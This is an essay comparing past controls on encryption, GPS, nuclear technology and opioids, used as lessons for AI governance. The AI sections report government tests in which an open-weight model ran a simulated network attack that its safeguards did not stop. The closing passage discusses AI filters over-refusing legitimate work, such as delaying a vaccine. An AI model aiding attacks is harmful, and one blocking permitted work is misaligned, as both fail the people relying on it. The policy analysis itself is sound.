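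Civilians found a way to correct the deliberate errors in the GPS signal. A ground station at a precisely known position can measure the error in its GPS reading and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995) put the resulting accuracy at 5 to 10 metres or better. The US Coast Guard and the aviation regulator were planning their own correction networks, so one part of the government was paying to remove errors that another part had added. By 2000, 34 countries had installed correction beacons, according to the official list *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*.

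So a mining company's loss was mostly the price of the extra equipment. People who couldn't afford it, or who were out of range of a beacon, lost accuracy. A basic car navigator could be wrong by a block or two, and rescuers couldn't tell which side of a divided highway a caller was on.

The Pentagon argued that most enemies would use the uncorrected signal because it took less skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy any correction stations. The National Research Council disagreed, arguing that anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could install a correction station in less than an hour, and that it would be hard to find. It added that an enemy who only wanted to terrorise a city with chemical weapons didn't need accuracy better than 100 metres. The council recommended jamming GPS in a war zone instead, which would deny an enemy the corrected signals as well.

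The U.S. government's *1996 GPS Policy* (1996) promised to stop degrading civilian GPS signals within a decade and to give the armed forces time to prepare. By then, civilian sales of GPS equipment were about three times military sales. The government stopped the degradation on 1 May 2000, six years before the deadline. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, cited assessments that stopping would have minimal impact on national security, and said the military had shown it could deny the signal region by region.

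Officials expected civilian GPS accuracy to improve from 100 metres to 20 when the US government stopped degrading the signal. In the first few hours, one receiver had an error of 2.8 metres, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. Comparing that with 100 metres somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the 100-metre figure was a limit that covered about 95 percent of readings. In 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites that couldn't degrade the signal.

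This is probably the best example of a control that gave people time to prepare, which they then used. It had a deadline, the military was responsible for preparing, and a narrower control was ready to replace it. But civilians waited ten years for it to end, and halfway through, the council already thought it was failing. The council also hoped that ending it might prevent rival systems, but Europe still built Galileo.

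### Nuclear technology

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

Nuclear controls depend on the difficulty of making bomb material. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb typically uses about 90 percent. Enrichment takes large centrifuge plants, and the main alternative, extracting plutonium from used fuel, also takes specialised facilities. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) describe US agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for ordinary reactors but agree not to enrich uranium themselves or use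 the types of reactor best suited to making plutonium.

The line between peaceful and military nuclear work is somewhat less sharp than Klyman and Piliero say. France, for example, extracts plutonium from used fuel to make more reactor fuel. A plant that enriches uranium to 4 percent has also done about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent, and the same centrifuges can do the rest. The treaty therefore needs inspectors as well as a rule about enrichment percentages.

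Most countries that wanted nuclear technology only for electricity lost little from the controls on it, since they could buy fuel, though they came to depend on a few suppliers. India, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, lost more. In 1974 it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Suppliers then tightened their rules, and for three decades India had very limited access to foreign reactors and fuel. Some of its power stations ran well below capacity because they were short of uranium.

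India's bomb raises the question of whether peaceful nuclear help spreads weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 article *Spreading Temptation* analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced military threats. Trained scientists and working facilities make it easier to attempt a bomb.

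Other political scientists doubt this. Matthew Kroenig argues that proliferation comes from sensitive help, such as enrichment technology or weapon designs, rather than from ordinary reactors. A country that already wants a bomb may also seek civilian help as cover, in which case the help didn't create the ambition. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller accepts that civilian programmes increase a country's technical ability. But he argues that they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and that sanctions hurt more because the country relies on foreign suppliers.

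Fuhrmann and Miller may each be partly right. Help increases what a country can do, but it also lets the supplier see what the country is doing and gives the supplier something it can withdraw.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Controls deserve some of the credit for the lower number, along with alliances and the expense of building a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on what the nuclear case can teach AI policy, and several of them discuss what made a nonproliferation agreement possible. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to lock in America's lead. According to one of the reviewed studies, the later treaty succeeded because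 both superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

### Pain relief

Morphine relieves severe pain from cancer, injuries and surgery, but it is addictive. Under a 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, countries estimate each year how much of these drugs they need for medicine, report the estimate to an international board, and authorise every import and export. Within a country, prescriptions distinguish medical use from other use. The convention calls the drugs indispensable for relieving pain, so it was not meant to keep them from patients.

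In practice many patients who need morphine get none. The Lancet Commission on palliative care and pain relief, a group of experts convened by the medical journal, reported in 2017 that more than 61 million people a year experience serious suffering from illness that palliative care could ease. Over 80 percent of them live in low- and middle-income countries. Low-income countries received only 0.1 of the 298.5 tonnes of morphine and equivalent opioids distributed worldwide each year. The commission estimated that meeting the worldwide shortfall would cost only about $145 million a year at the lowest prices that rich countries pay.

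Strict controls are only one reason. Poor countries also lack doctors who can prescribe morphine, and companies make little profit from such a cheap drug. But the commission blamed an excessive focus on preventing non-medical use. India provides clearer evidence of the effect of controls, because its law changed while much else stayed the same. A 1985 narcotics act imposed long minimum sentences and required hospitals to obtain several licences from different offices. Many pharmacies stopped stocking morphine, and medical use fell by about 97 percent over the next 12 years. Parliament simplified the licences in 2014.

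Loose prescribing can also cause harm, as it did in the United States. Drug companies promoted opioids heavily from the late 1990s, and doctors prescribed them for many kinds of long-term pain. Overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When doctors then cut back, some patients who had relied on the drugs for years lost them abruptly, and many people already addicted turned to heroin or illegal fentanyl. Controls on opioids can therefore prevent serious harm, although nobody knows how much diversion the very strict ones in poor countries prevent. Uganda has tried a narrower approach, letting specially trained nurses prescribe liquid morphine that a hospice makes cheaply from powder.

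The Indian rules lasted for almost thirty years, probably because few people with influence noticed the harm. An official who approves a licence may get the blame if someone steals the drugs, but hardly anyone blames an official when a cancer patient dies in pain at home. Dying patients also mostly lack lobbyists, unlike the software companies that wanted to export encryption.

### The cases side by side

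| Control | What separated good use from bad | What legitimate users lost | Misuse prevented | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Strength of the product, later the type of customer | Security, at home as well as abroad | Gains for intelligence agencies, mostly secret | Mostly ended in 2000, when substitutes and commerce had outgrown it |
| Degraded GPS | Possession of a military key | Accuracy, or the cost of corrections | Probably little by 1995 | Ended in 2000, replaced by regional jamming |
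| Nuclear treaty | Level of enrichment, checked by inspectors | Independence in fuel; much more for states outside the treaty | Probably substantial, but hard to separate from other causes | Still in force |
| Medical opioids | Prescriptions and licences | Pain relief for millions in poorer countries | Some addiction and diversion | Still in force, with local reforms |

How much legitimate users lost seems to have depended more on whether they had another way to get what they needed than on how strict the rule was. A surveyor could buy a correction receiver and a country could buy reactor fuel, but a patient in rural India had no substitute for morphine. The encryption and GPS controls ended after well-organised industries had developed around the restricted product. This is some reason to worry more about scattered users, such as independent virologists, than about large software companies.

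### Copyable, like encryption

As with encryption software, anyone who has an AI model's file can copy it. Models distributed this way are also becoming more capable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish in July. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

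The encryption analogy can mislead, though, mainly because the two technologies do different things. Encryption protects the people who use it. Criminals can hide behind it, but they can't use it to break into a hospital's computers, as they could with an AI model that writes attacks. That society benefited from lifting controls on encryption is therefore weak evidence that it would benefit from lifting them on such a model. A model that repairs software is a much closer match to encryption.

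Encryption also became good enough that once everyone had 128-bit keys, there was little left to control. But AI keeps improving, so a government that can no longer contain last year's model may still have reason to restrict the next one.

The third difference is size. Zimmermann's program ran on a home computer, but Kimi K3 is too large for one. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each would fill about 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A criminal group could still rent that many chips, and 18 is far below the 750 that would trigger America's November rule on data centres.

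### Partly dependent on scarce hardware, like nuclear work

Training the strongest models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so chips seem comparable to enriched uranium. Supporters of this comparison also like the nuclear treaty and inspections that came with uranium controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers them one of the strongest precedents for AI because states agreed on rules and independent inspectors could check compliance.

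AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against modelling AI controls on nuclear ones. Smugglers have moved large numbers of controlled chips to China, and the companies that dominate chipmaking may lose their lead. The value of AI also rises gradually with its quality, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

An even more basic difference is that every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas a copied model doesn't have to be trained again. The nuclear comparison is therefore fairly good for deciding who can build the next frontier model, but poor for deciding who can use one whose weights are already public.

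Critics, including Klyman and Piliero, also object that AI has no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, arguing that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is structurally impossible because they are the same technology. This argument is convincing about the model itself but too strong about its use, since filters on hosted models can block some uses and allow others.

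Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is still worth making despite the differences, because a policy that won't transfer can be a useful warning. The failure of the 1946 plan, for instance, suggests that China is unlikely to accept a scheme that preserves America's lead in AI, even if American officials think it's fair.

### Checkable in use, when hosted

GPS satellites only broadcast, so their operators couldn't tell who was using the signal. The military could either degrade the signal for everyone without a key or give everyone a good one. A developer that hosts a model can judge each request, so controls on hosted AI should be able to spare legitimate users much more than degrading GPS did, and misuse filters already do.

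Controls on AI may be harder to end than the controls on GPS were. One government owned the GPS satellites, and it had found that it could jam the signal regionally in a war instead. No single government controls the world's AI models, and there is no comparable way to block dangerous help in one region without affecting the rest of the world.

Opioid controls are closer to the vetting programmes for hosted models, since a trained person judges each case and somebody keeps records. A developer can see more than a pharmacist, who doesn't know what happens to the tablets once the patient goes home. But developers lose this advantage when people run a model themselves. For that reason, *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) proposes taxing developers according to how much their models add to the risk of weapons of mass destruction, and spending the money on monitoring and prevention.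 The tax would give developers a reason to be careful before publishing a model's weights.

The opioid comparison probably overstates what most blocked AI users lose. Someone whose question Fable 5 refuses usually gets an answer from an older model, which is a much smaller loss than going without morphine after surgery. The comparison may also understate the danger of misuse, because a stolen box of tablets can't start a pandemic. It is most useful as a warning about incentives. A developer whose model helps a terrorist would face investigations and perhaps ruin, but if its filter delayed a vaccine, people would rarely trace the delay to the filter. Like the officials who license morphine, developers have much stronger reasons to prevent misuse than to avoid blocking legitimate use.
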